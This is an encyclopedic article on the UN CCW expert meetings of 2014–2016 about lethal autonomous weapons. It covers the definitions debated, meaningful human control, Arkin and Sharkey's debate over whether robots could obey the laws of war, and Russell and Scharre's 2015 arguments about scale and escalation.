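# Roboticists and AI researchers at the UN meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

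## The Geneva meetings and the scientists invited to speak

Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discussed them at three meetings at the United Nations in Geneva between May 2014 and April 2016. Sessions opened with talks by invited experts, including roboticists, computer scientists, lawyers and military officers. Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey (2014), Stuart Russell (2015) and Paul Scharre (2014 and 2015) made the main technical arguments. They disagreed about whether a machine could ever follow the laws of war and whether states should ban such weapons before anyone fielded them.

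### The treaty and its procedure

The meetings took place under the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention is mostly a framework. Its specific rules are in protocols, and states can add one when a new weapon worries them. The existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The laser protocol of 1995 came up constantly in Geneva because states had adopted it before any army used such lasers in the field. Advocates of a pre-emptive ban wanted states to do the same with autonomous weapons.

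By mid-2016 the CCW had 123 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The parties decide by consensus, so any agreement would have the consent of the major military powers, but any one party could block it. In a piece for the Carnegie Council, Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief when the talks began, contrasted this rule with that of the General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

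The subject reached the CCW quickly. Human Rights Watch published its first long report on it in November 2012, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, formed the next spring to seek a ban. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, then called in a report for a moratorium while states worked out what rules they wanted. According to the Arms Control Association, civil society groups took up Heyns's report and urged the CCW's members to hold a meeting. Twenty states responded when Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and several of them, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to handle the matter. The CCW's members agreed to do so on 15 November 2013.

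That chronology comes from Wareham (2014), *Report on Activities*, the first of three reports that Mary Wareham wrote as the campaign's coordinator. The reports record the meetings in detail, but the campaign was a party to the dispute. Their dates and head counts are easy to trust, while their judgements about where "consensus" was emerging need more care.

In 2013 the members agreed to hold a four-day "informal meeting of experts" to discuss questions about the technology, after which the chair would report on the discussion under his own responsibility. The meeting could not negotiate a treaty and had no procedure for settling technical disputes. According to Acheson, in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, the chair's 2014 report recorded that many delegations found one concept useful while others wanted to study it further, and it listed a ban as one of four ways forward. Only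 the annual meeting of the treaty's members in November could decide what to do next.

The mandate for 2015, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces, was again to discuss and report. For 2016, the members also allowed the experts' meeting to "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", in the words UNODA quotes, and the meeting used that power to propose a formal successor, a Group of Governmental Experts.

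| Meeting | Chair | States attending | Invited speakers | Women among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | 86 or 87 | 18 | 0 |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 94 | 34 | 12 |

The attendance figures come from the campaign and vary slightly. For 2014, Wareham gives 87 states in the overview and 86 in the body of the same report (74 parties and signatories and 12 observers). The later reports give 87, as does *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, an account by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that took part. For 2015, *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) gives 88 states, while the campaign gives 90. By any of these counts, turnout was high for an informal meeting and rose each year.

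### The speakers and their role

The chair chose the invited experts. They can be called witnesses only loosely, since they took no oath and nobody cross-examined them. On the 2014 agenda, each thematic session begins with "kickoff presentations" and continues with "interventions" by delegations (CCW, 2014).

After Russell, Scharre and the Italian computer scientist Andrea Omicini spoke on the first technical panel of 2015, Canada asked how autonomous weapons might fit into deterrence, Cuba asked about harm to civilians and the marine environment, China asked about cyberwarfare, and Sierra Leone asked how to keep a human involved. None of the questions summarised in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015) asked a speaker for the evidence behind a forecast. A speaker's claim could therefore go untested during a session. The main exception was the 2014 debate between Arkin and Sharkey, two roboticists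 who had argued for years and who answered each other directly.

Some of the invited experts also belonged to organisations with a declared position. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that had co-founded the campaign, but the 2014 agenda lists him only as a professor at the University of Sheffield. The same agenda lists the philosopher Peter Asaro under ICRAC's name. In 2016 the invited speakers included Heather Roff, another ICRAC member, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, which had also co-founded the campaign. Other experts worked for governments. In 2014 an official of Japan's economy ministry and an officer of the French joint staff gave presentations. The invited experts were therefore not all disinterested, though this does not discredit what they told the delegates.

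All eighteen speakers in 2014 were men, as Wareham pointed out the following year. (The printed agenda lists seventeen; the eighteenth, Youngwoon Park of South Korea's defence research agency, appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*.) Biontino, who took over as chair, invited ten women among thirty speakers in 2015 and twelve among thirty-four in 2016. Change came more slowly on the technical side, where the panel of Russell, Omicini and Scharre was the only all-male one at the 2015 meeting.

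Ronald Arkin, a roboticist and professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, debated Sharkey at the 2014 meeting. He is known for research on building ethical constraints into military robots.

Noel Sharkey, also a roboticist, was a professor at Sheffield and the chair of ICRAC. He argued the opposing side in 2014 and spoke again in 2016, this time from the floor on ICRAC's behalf.

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used textbook on artificial intelligence. He addressed the 2015 meeting on its opening afternoon.

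Paul Scharre spoke at the 2014 and 2015 meetings. He is a policy analyst and former Pentagon official, not a roboticist, and worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The delegates began without an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons and never settled on one. CNAS's essay *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), published two months after the first meeting, described a great deal of confusion about what was being debated, since "autonomous robot" can call to mind anything from a household vacuum cleaner to the Terminator.

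Raja Chatila, a roboticist at France's national research centre, the CNRS, had tried to prevent this in the first technical talk of 2014. He divided autonomy into four capacities: collecting data through sensors, interpreting the data, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Engineers can develop each capacity to a different degree, so a machine may sense very well but interpret badly. Chatila also treated autonomy as relative, since a system that copes alone in an empty, orderly setting may fail in a crowded one. He thought complex tasks in changing situations would require a real-time understanding of events that was out of reach in the near future.

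Scharre spoke next and warned delegates against treating machines as people. He said that a weapon responds to inputs from its environment, and that calling this response a "decision" invites misunderstanding. The United States similarly argued that people set the criteria and the machine matches what it senses against them. This is a fair description of software, but it leaves open the practical question of how much a commander knows, at launch, about what will match the criteria.

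The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, focused on a weapon's "critical functions" rather than on autonomy in general. Its statement to the first meeting, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), listed these functions as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Under this approach, a weapon that performs them independently is autonomous, however simple its software and whether or not it can steer itself. This is close to the definition in Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), which describes weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention".

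The ICRC's definition excludes a remotely piloted drone, which may fly itself along a route and keep its camera on a vehicle, because a person judges that the vehicle is a target and fires the missile. A missile-defence system on a warship can go through all of Chatila's steps in seconds: the radar picks up an object, the software classifies it as an incoming missile, and the gun fires while a sailor watches and can intervene. The definition includes this system because it selects and attacks targets, although it has one narrow task, against one kind of object, close to the ship. In the terms of Scharre's talk, CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), the drone's pilot is "in the loop", because the drone waits for a human action before it attacks, and the sailor is "on the loop", because the gun does not wait.

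A drone might patrol a district, search for armoured vehicles and attack those it finds. It would perform the same critical functions as the ship's gun, but with far fewer limits on them. At launch, nobody would know which vehicle it would strike or who would be standing beside it. Most of the worry in Geneva was about weapons like this.

Several governments preferred much narrower definitions. In 2016 the United Kingdom described a fully autonomous weapon as one capable of understanding a commander's higher-level intent, including the reasons behind it. The searching drone would not meet this definition, since it only compares shapes or signals with a stored pattern. The UK had told the 2015 meeting that it had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons, but under this definition that statement did not cover the drone. Switzerland proposed a broader definition, covering any system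 that replaces a human, even partly, in tasks that the laws of war govern, notably targeting. India declined to offer a definition and called the existing ones "self-serving", designed either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them.

In 2016 at least sixteen states affirmed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016). The ICRC had told the same forum in 2014 that some weapons with autonomy in their critical functions were already in use. Both statements can be true because they refer to different weapons.

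### The legal rules and the idea of human control

International humanitarian law, the rules for the conduct of armed conflict, applies to any weapon, and no participant disputed this. Two of its rules dominated the technical argument. *Distinction* obliges attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects. Distinction depends partly on recognition, which better sensors and software can improve, though a uniform is easier to recognise than an intention to surrender. To apply proportionality, a program would have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit.

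*Meaningful human control* is a proposed standard that no treaty contained. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) recounts that Article 36 coined the phrase and applied it to "individual attacks", meaning that people should keep real control over each attack rather than merely switch a system on. The phrase appealed to diplomats because it shifted the discussion from what the machine can do to what the person must do. Moyes also proposed some requirements for such control: the technology should be predictable and reliable; the people using it should have accurate information about the objective and the surroundings; they should be able to judge and act in time; and someone should be accountable for the result.

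States continued to disagree about how much human control was enough. Eighteen expressed interest in "meaningful human control" in the opening debate of 2015, while France called the concept "too vague". The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its 2012 policy, and argued that people also exercise judgment when they develop, buy and deploy a weapon, long before an attack. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, feared that governments would adopt the standard instead. The campaign considered the standard equivalent to a ban, since a duty to keep control over every attack would rule out any weapon that operated without it. Broad support for the phrase in Geneva is therefore weak evidence that states agreed on what it required. The 2016 meeting settled on "appropriate human involvement" as wording that everyone could accept.

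By then the organisers had also tried to ground the discussion in existing technology. Six experts opened the 2016 meeting's first thematic session, on "mapping autonomy". Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented a new survey of autonomy in military systems. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* assumed that it would be premature to try to control such weapons without understanding the technology better. Roff gave examples of autonomy in the critical functions of current weapons. Mark Höpflinger spoke about swarms and about teams of humans and machines, David Shim about the spread of drones, and Leon Kester about systems that learn and adapt. Didier Danet set a stricter test for LAWS, requiring that they move freely, be able to aim and fire a lethal weapon, and operate in total autonomy. Egypt's delegate took the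 opposite view to SIPRI on control, asking what the difficulty was in banning the weapons first if everyone agreed that they did not exist.

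## Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers? Arkin and Sharkey in 2014

Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey debated late on the first afternoon of the 2014 meeting. The programme, which Reaching Critical Will reproduces, lists their debate as "The pros and cons of LAWS". Arkin argued that a ban would be premature because robots might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Sharkey replied that no known method would let a machine comply with the laws of war. They had made the same arguments two months earlier at a Red Cross meeting in Geneva. Their summaries in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) are more detailed than the campaign's notes of the debate.

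### Arkin's case

Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that soldiers under the strain of combat will keep breaking the rules. As evidence, Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office, which had surveyed American soldiers and Marines in Iraq.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
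| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels.

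The finding about anger helps Arkin's case most, since a machine feels none. But "mistreatment" in this survey meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. A robot without anger would prevent only the deaths that anger causes, and the figures do not show how many civilians died because soldiers were angry and how many died in lawful attacks or through honest mistakes.

Arkin also argues that a robot need not put its own survival first. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A commander can let a robot wait and accept losing it if the driver is a bomber. Arkin adds that robots will have better sensors than people and will combine information from many sources faster. They could also report crimes by the soldiers beside them. They need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress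 to fit new information to what they already believe. As an example, Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin argues that robots need not be perfect, only better than human soldiers at obeying the laws of war. He calls this attainable, "but not soon and not easily". He relies on "bounded morality", the idea that a robot with one narrow mission needs only the rules that matter for that mission. If robots did better than soldiers, he argues, they would save civilian lives, and there might even be a moral duty to use them. He points out that Human Rights Watch had seen such a duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities. He objects that a ban would stop the research before anyone knew whether robots could meet his standard.

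The survey comes from a counterinsurgency, in which troops worked among civilians every day. Arkin (2015) would keep autonomous weapons out of counterinsurgencies and use them in high-intensity wars between states, because they would meet fewer civilians there. The missions he suggests include clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone. These limits make the proposal safer, but they also keep the robots out of the setting in which he documents the human failings.

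### The ethical governor

Arkin had also tried to build part of such a machine. With support from the US Army Research Office, his laboratory at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. His 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, sets out the design, which works roughly as follows:

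1. The robot's control software proposes to fire, and the governor holds the command.
2. The governor assembles the evidence: the type of target, its location, what stands nearby and what the mission orders say.
3. It compares the evidence with a list of prohibitions, which programmers have drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. If no prohibition applies, it checks whether the orders actually call for force against this target. If they do not, it blocks the attack.
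5. If they do, it searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination that should destroy the target while keeping civilian harm within a limit. The limit depends on how militarily necessary the target is. If no combination qualifies, the robot holds fire.

One of Arkin's test scenarios is based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan. An American drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters standing in rows, apparently at a funeral, and the Americans held fire because the group was in a cemetery. In the simulated version, a drone with orders to attack enemy forces inside a marked zone finds such a gathering there. But the drone's data also show a cemetery, and one of the prohibitions protects cultural sites. The governor therefore blocks the attack at the third step, without going on to calculate civilian harm.

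The program reached the same answer as the officers, but the simulation had already labelled the crowd at the funeral "enemy forces". A real drone would have had to tell fighters from mourners, which is the hardest part of the task, and the governor's decisions can only be as good as that judgement.

Arkin acknowledged this in his 2010 article, where he listed telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained, along with turning treaties into rules a machine can use. He described the work as "baby-steps" and said the prototype had run only in simulation.

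Arkin set strict conditions for using such weapons. He wrote in 2013 that under existing law, nobody may develop or use them until the weapons can demonstrate adequate distinction and proportionality, and a human must always bear responsibility. In Geneva, according to Wareham, he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and established whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. In 2015 he added that he was "not averse to a ban" if the benefits proved unachievable, and that designers should include a way for people to override the weapon while it runs.

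Neither roboticist wanted anyone to deploy these weapons in 2014, but they disagreed about what should happen next. Arkin also called a ban unenforceable, recalling that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. That objection also applies to the moratorium he proposed, which inspectors would find just as hard to verify.

### Sharkey's objections

Sharkey's summary for the ICRC lists the minimum that a fully autonomous weapon must be able to do to comply with the laws of war:

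- distinguish between military and non-military persons and objects;
- determine whether a target is legitimate;
- make proportionality decisions;
- adapt to changing circumstances;
- handle unexpected actions by an enemy who adapts;
- deal with other autonomous systems whose combat algorithms are unknown.

He thought computers were unlikely to meet all of these requirements in the foreseeable future. After decades of research, he wrote, automatic target recognition worked only with military objects against uncluttered backgrounds, such as tanks in the desert and ships at sea. It was unreliable among buildings, trees and traffic, and armies did not use it there. It was harder still to tell whether a person was a lawful target, because wounded or surrendering soldiers are not. Sharkey expected sensors and vision software to improve in the longer term. Image recognition has improved greatly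 since 2014, so this is now the most dated part of his case.

Sharkey's point about legitimacy is less dated. A camera might correctly identify a truck, but whether anyone may attack it depends on what it is carrying and for whom. He notes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"* that a military objective can unpredictably become a civilian hub, so someone has to reassess it on the spot.

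On proportionality, Sharkey accepted that software can help reduce civilian harm, but he wrote that military advantage "is not a quantitative measure". Suppose a program predicts that destroying a bridge will kill five civilians. Whether that is excessive depends on the bridge's military value at the time, which is high if an enemy column is about to cross it and may be very low if the column has already passed. Sharkey wanted an experienced commander to make this judgement. Arkin's governor compares harm with necessity, but it starts from a rating of necessity that may be out of date by the time the robot finds its target.

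The last two requirements concern the enemy. Sharkey argued that opponents would study an autonomous weapon and learn to "game" it, so that it struck targets its owners never intended. If both sides had such weapons, each side's software would react to the other's, and developers could not test this in advance because the other side keeps its algorithms secret. Sharkey also said that nobody could formally verify the programs, meaning prove mathematically that they meet their specification. Even a complete proof would not show that the specification covered what the enemy actually did.

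### Five levels of supervision

Sharkey proposed that states stop grading how autonomous a machine is and grade what the human does instead.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable, given proper conditions for deciding |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable, given proper conditions for deciding |
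| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve it | Could be acceptable, given enough time to deliberate |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Levels 3 and 4 match Scharre's distinction between a human in the loop and one on the loop. Sharkey returned to the difference at a CCW meeting in April 2018, where he warned that people with limited time to veto tend to accept only the evidence already in front of them, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*. A hurried approval at level 3 has much the same weakness, so he insisted on time to deliberate.

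Sharkey made one exception, for missile-defence guns such as the Phalanx. They look like level 4, but he thought they "may be acceptable" against military objects because they repeat a small set of actions in uncluttered surroundings with little risk to civilians. He did not count them as fully autonomous, whereas Arkin cited the Phalanx as proof that autonomous weapons already existed. The exception suggests that Sharkey's argument depends on a weapon's surroundings as well as the amount of supervision. This brings him closer to Arkin's idea of bounded missions than the tone of the debate implied.

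### Questions from the room

The chair opened the floor, and after a silence Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace Prize winner attending with the campaign, asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. She added that even if robots might be inevitable, giving them decisions over life and death was not. A Chinese delegate, speaking in a personal capacity, worried that "we're trying to design even more lethal ways of killing" and reminded the room of the UN's old goal of general and complete disarmament. Sierra Leone's delegation asked why Arkin was so optimistic about a machine that could take human life.

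Arkin had a chance to respond before the session closed, but Wareham does not record the answers. The comparison with precision-guided weapons in his writings partly answers Williams, because such weapons can spare civilians whatever their makers' motives. But her question still exposes a weakness in his argument, which depends on armies buying cautious robots that accept destruction rather than shoot at an uncertain target. Arkin himself listed the objection that the military might not want robots with the right to refuse an order.

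### Would a better average record be enough?

If Arkin's robot existed and killed half as many civilians as soldiers did on the same missions, that record would be a strong argument for adopting it, but it would not make any particular attack lawful. Distinction and proportionality apply to each attack, so a commander cannot offset an indiscriminate strike with careful ones. The law does not require perfection either, since a soldier who takes proper care and still makes a mistake has not committed a war crime. Arkin's conditions allow for this, because he wanted the robot to demonstrate compliance with the law as well as outperform soldiers.

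Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, told the 2014 meeting that it was not technically impossible for robots to distinguish targets as well as soldiers do. The United Kingdom, which did not support a ban, was more doubtful a year later. According to Wareham, it listed ten questions that its staff ask when they validate a target, and said that answering them would take programming "beyond even that envisaged for the future".

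Even comparing averages is difficult. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, argues that nobody can directly compare a machine's reliability at a task with a human's, because a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and where. The useful comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. Arkin's survey provides only half of that comparison, because it describes soldiers with rifles and no one had data on soldiers who deploy robots.

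Machines also fail differently from soldiers. In his paper for the Red Cross meeting, Darren Ansell, an engineer at the University of Central Lancashire, explained how a robot's errors build up. The robot senses its surroundings, classifies what it senses, infers what is happening, and then makes and selects a plan. Uncertainty at each stage carries over to the next. If four stages were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 66% of the time.

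In April 2015 Ansell told the CCW meeting that software can fail because of false or missing requirements, incorrect algorithms or code, inadequate testing, unexpected use, or vulnerability to cyberattack. Several of these problems would get past an ethical governor. If the programmers left out a rule, the governor would apply the others correctly and approve an attack that only the missing rule prohibited. Unlike one soldier's panic, a fault in the code would be present in every copy of the robot. Robots with a good average record could therefore still have a rare failure that affects a whole fleet at once.

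More capable AI has not removed this concern. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) predicts that AI in weapons will share the faults of self-driving cars, including hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty and failures that stay hidden until conditions change. It calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons, where precision and predictability are critical. The paper reasons from cars and does not measure how often AI-assisted targeting picks the wrong target. Unlike Sharkey, it favours strict testing and governance over an outright ban.

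### Would remote control do as well?

Some participants in the Red Cross meeting objected that remotely operated weapons could provide many of the same advantages. This is the strongest reply to Arkin, because several of the benefits he lists do not depend on autonomy. A remotely operated robot is as expendable as an autonomous one, so its operator can also risk waiting at the checkpoint. The robot can carry the same sensors and record the same crimes.

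Remote control still relies on the operator's judgment, which can fail. Arkin noted that drone crews had been at fault in civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and he feared that distance makes killing feel unreal. An operator in a safe room may be less frightened than a soldier at a checkpoint but can still misread a scene to fit their expectations. Remote control also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The United States pointed out in 2014 that a weapon able to deactivate itself at the last moment might spare people when its operators had lost contact with it.

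But Arkin's governor is essentially a veto that calls off attacks, and engineers could fit one to a weapon that a human aims and fires. Arkin came close to this position in 2015, when he welcomed the idea of "ethical advisory systems" to help soldiers decide. Full autonomy would mostly add speed and the ability to keep attacking without a communications link, which armies value but which do little for civilians.

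### From "not yet" to "never"

Sharkey said that machines could not comply with the laws of war "for the foreseeable future", but the campaign wanted a permanent ban. Israel objected in 2014 that it was "unfounded" to argue that autonomous weapons could never reach certain capabilities. Sweden thought that the law effectively ruled out their use at that stage, but that technology might overcome the problem. Taken alone, the claim that machines cannot yet comply supports a moratorium, which Arkin proposed. Scharre made a similar objection to bans that rest on the state of technology.

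Arkin's confidence went beyond the evidence too. He saw "no fundamental scientific barriers" to robots that behave better than soldiers. But Ludovic Righetti, the roboticist who spoke on civilian machines at the Red Cross meeting, separated limits that money and time would probably overcome, such as computing power and sensor quality, from scientific problems that nobody knew how to solve. He counted human-level understanding of the world among the unsolved problems, and thought it impossible to predict when or whether anyone would achieve it. Klincewicz, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015), grants Arkin that robots lack the psychological failings of soldiers and calls this a compelling moral justification. He adds that their software must first solve the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out which of countless facts matter to a decision.

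Some of Sharkey's objections would still hold if the technology improved, which is necessary to justify a permanent ban. He argued that delegating the decision to kill crosses "a fundamental moral line", however accurate the machine. He also warned that these weapons would spread quickly, could set off conflicts by accident and would make it easier to start wars. Stuart Russell, who thought accuracy was the wrong thing to argue about, developed the security concern a year later.

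At the 2015 meeting, Greece asked "for the sake of argument" what the legal basis would be for prohibiting autonomous weapons if they could fully comply with the laws of war. It answered that the matter came down to whether humans should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. The ICRC has since settled on a position between Arkin's and Sharkey's. In a 2026 paper, it calls for binding new rules against the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and says that the aim is not to ban them all.

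## Where would autonomous weapons lead? Russell and Scharre in 2015

Stuart Russell and Paul Scharre spoke on the same panel on 13 April 2015, the opening afternoon of the second meeting. Arkin and Sharkey had argued about whether a machine could obey the laws of war. Russell and Scharre were more concerned with what would happen once many states or armed groups had such machines. Russell mainly feared that the weapons would work and that someone would use them to kill on a huge scale. Scharre feared that they would malfunction, or react to one another in ways nobody had planned, and so start or widen a war. Russell favoured a ban, while Scharre wanted governments to negotiate limits.

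### Russell's three tasks

Russell described the talk in a 2022 essay, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He remembered that his tasks were to clear up confusion about "autonomy", judge whether anyone could build the weapons, and weigh the arguments for and against them.

He explained autonomy, which does not require self-awareness or malice, by comparing a weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but it soon reaches positions that no one has seen before, and its own calculations determine which pieces it takes. An autonomous weapon likewise selects targets using camera images taken after launch, which the person who launched it does not have.

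Scharre drew a different lesson that afternoon from a similar comparison, with the chess computer Deep Blue. According to the text CNAS published, he stressed that an autonomous weapon still operates under instructions and rules of engagement that people have written.

To assess feasibility, Russell divided the weapon into a vehicle, a way to perceive its surroundings, a way to make tactical decisions and a lethal payload. By 2015 engineers had all four. Small drones flew in formation and regrouped inside buildings, the software in self-driving cars tracked people and vehicles on video, other programs made tactical choices in games, and armies had armed their remotely piloted aircraft. Mark Gubrud, who spoke at the meeting for ICRAC and covered it for The New Atlantis (2015), reported Russell's claim that computers had matched people at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object.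 Gubrud added that people can recognise far more than a thousand categories.

Estimates of how long it would take to put the parts together differed widely. Human Rights Watch and a group of twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners said 20 to 30 years. Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and Britain's defence ministry thought that some autonomy was "probably achievable now" in certain scenarios. Russell could not understand the campaigners' figure. The campaigners may have had a different weapon in mind, because it is much easier to build a machine that finds and attacks a person than one that can tell whether the attack is lawful. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) makes this distinction, calling locating and killing "relatively simple tasks" compared with the judgements that the law requires.

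Russell also thought an autonomous weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car, which must almost never make a mistake. A weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, he wrote, and an army worried about failures could send three. If failures are independent, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one of the three works, but also a 48.8% chance that at least one fails. If failing means hitting a bystander, sending more weapons makes that more likely. An army or a terrorist group could therefore find these weapons useful long before anyone could use them lawfully.

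Russell gave little weight to the hope that robot armies would fight each other and spare people. If that were how wars worked, he wrote, states could settle them by playing tiddlywinks. He took more seriously Arkin's claim, made a year earlier, that the weapons would save civilians. That claim assumes that armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If the machines halved civilian deaths per attack, but were so cheap and convenient that armies attacked ten times as often, five times as many civilians would die.

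Russell later used piloted drones in Ukraine as an example involving soldiers. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing, he says that drones have made attacks more accurate by dropping grenades into trenches and spotting for artillery, and that this has probably increased casualties among soldiers.

### The argument about scale

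Each remotely piloted drone needs someone's attention, so an attack with ten thousand of them takes a large force of trained people. Autonomous weapons need no supervision after launch, so one person or a small group could launch as many as they could afford. Russell expected the weapons to become small and cheap once they no longer had to be built around a human being. In 2023 he imagined a price as low as a landmine's, about £6, at which a million would cost £6 million. He described the endpoint as "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

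By "selective" he meant that attackers could choose victims by age, sex or ethnicity. They could also capture a city without ruining it or leaving it radioactive, which makes such weapons more tempting than nuclear ones. An attack with drones could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing a line that everyone recognises, such as the use of a nuclear bomb.

According to Gubrud, the delegates had been discussing whether the weapons of the near future would be acceptable, and Russell urged them to ask "what is the end point of the arms race" and whether humanity would want to reach it. He expected physics, not shortcomings in AI, to limit what the weapons could do.

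The argument is strong on supervision but weaker on everything else an attack requires, since people would still have to make, store, transport and launch a million drones, and their opponents would build defences. Russell acknowledged that the scenario was speculative. Wareham records that China's delegation was also cautious, saying that nobody knew what these future systems would look like, so states could not quickly conclude whether they would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. But Russell's argument does not require a million drones, because a few thousand would give a small group a power that until now only armies have had.

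Russell appealed to governments' self-interest because he doubted that moral arguments alone would move them. He used biological weapons as his precedent. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon came to believe that they would make the United States less safe and renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped to start negotiations on the treaty that bans them. Russell hoped both countries would reason the same way about autonomous weapons. But he recalled that his talk pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and annoyed the Americans and the British, who he suspected wanted to keep their military lead. He has since criticised what he calls the "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own side and its allies will have the new weapons.

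Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a ban could work even if terrorists ignored it, because it only has to prevent mass production. He thought that trying to contain the software was probably futile, but that a factory making these weapons in very large numbers would be difficult to hide. A group that converts a few civilian drones gains nothing from autonomy, he argued, because human pilots do better at that scale. He also suggested that a treaty require piloted weapons to keep their onboard computers physically separate from the firing circuits, so that a software update could not make them autonomous. In 2015 he had sounded more confident about inspection, telling delegates that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and that it should be possible to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allowed meaningful human control.

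### Did both sides worry too much about accuracy?

In the 2022 essay, Russell called the emphasis on accidental targeting a strategic mistake. Human Rights Watch had warned, for example, that a robot might shoot a child holding a toy gun. Better recognition software would address that concern, but it would also make deliberate massacres easier.

Yet his evidence to the Lords suggests that the warning had an effect. He said that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly armies had introduced autonomous weapons, and he attributed part of the delay to legal caution. American policymakers had told him they were worried about violating the laws of war, above all the rule of distinction, which Heyns had raised in 2013. Commanders who launch a weapon they know cannot distinguish civilians cannot claim they made an honest mistake. The argument about accuracy may therefore have restrained governments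 more than Russell's argument about scale, even though better technology could invalidate it.

### Scharre's case for human judgment

Scharre asked delegates to focus on the task a machine performs rather than its intelligence. A toaster and a landmine are both simple automatic devices, but they do very different jobs. Militaries had used homing missiles and torpedoes for over 70 years, and operators cannot control some of them after firing. But a person normally launches them at a specific target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own.

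Scharre gave three reasons why armies might want full autonomy. The first was speed, and at least 30 countries already had supervised defences that could fire automatically at incoming rockets and missiles. The second was that jamming could cut a weapon off from its operator. But he pointed out that a connection as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem would let a person approve a new target, so this reason applied only when contact failed completely. The third was the fear that others would build the weapons first.

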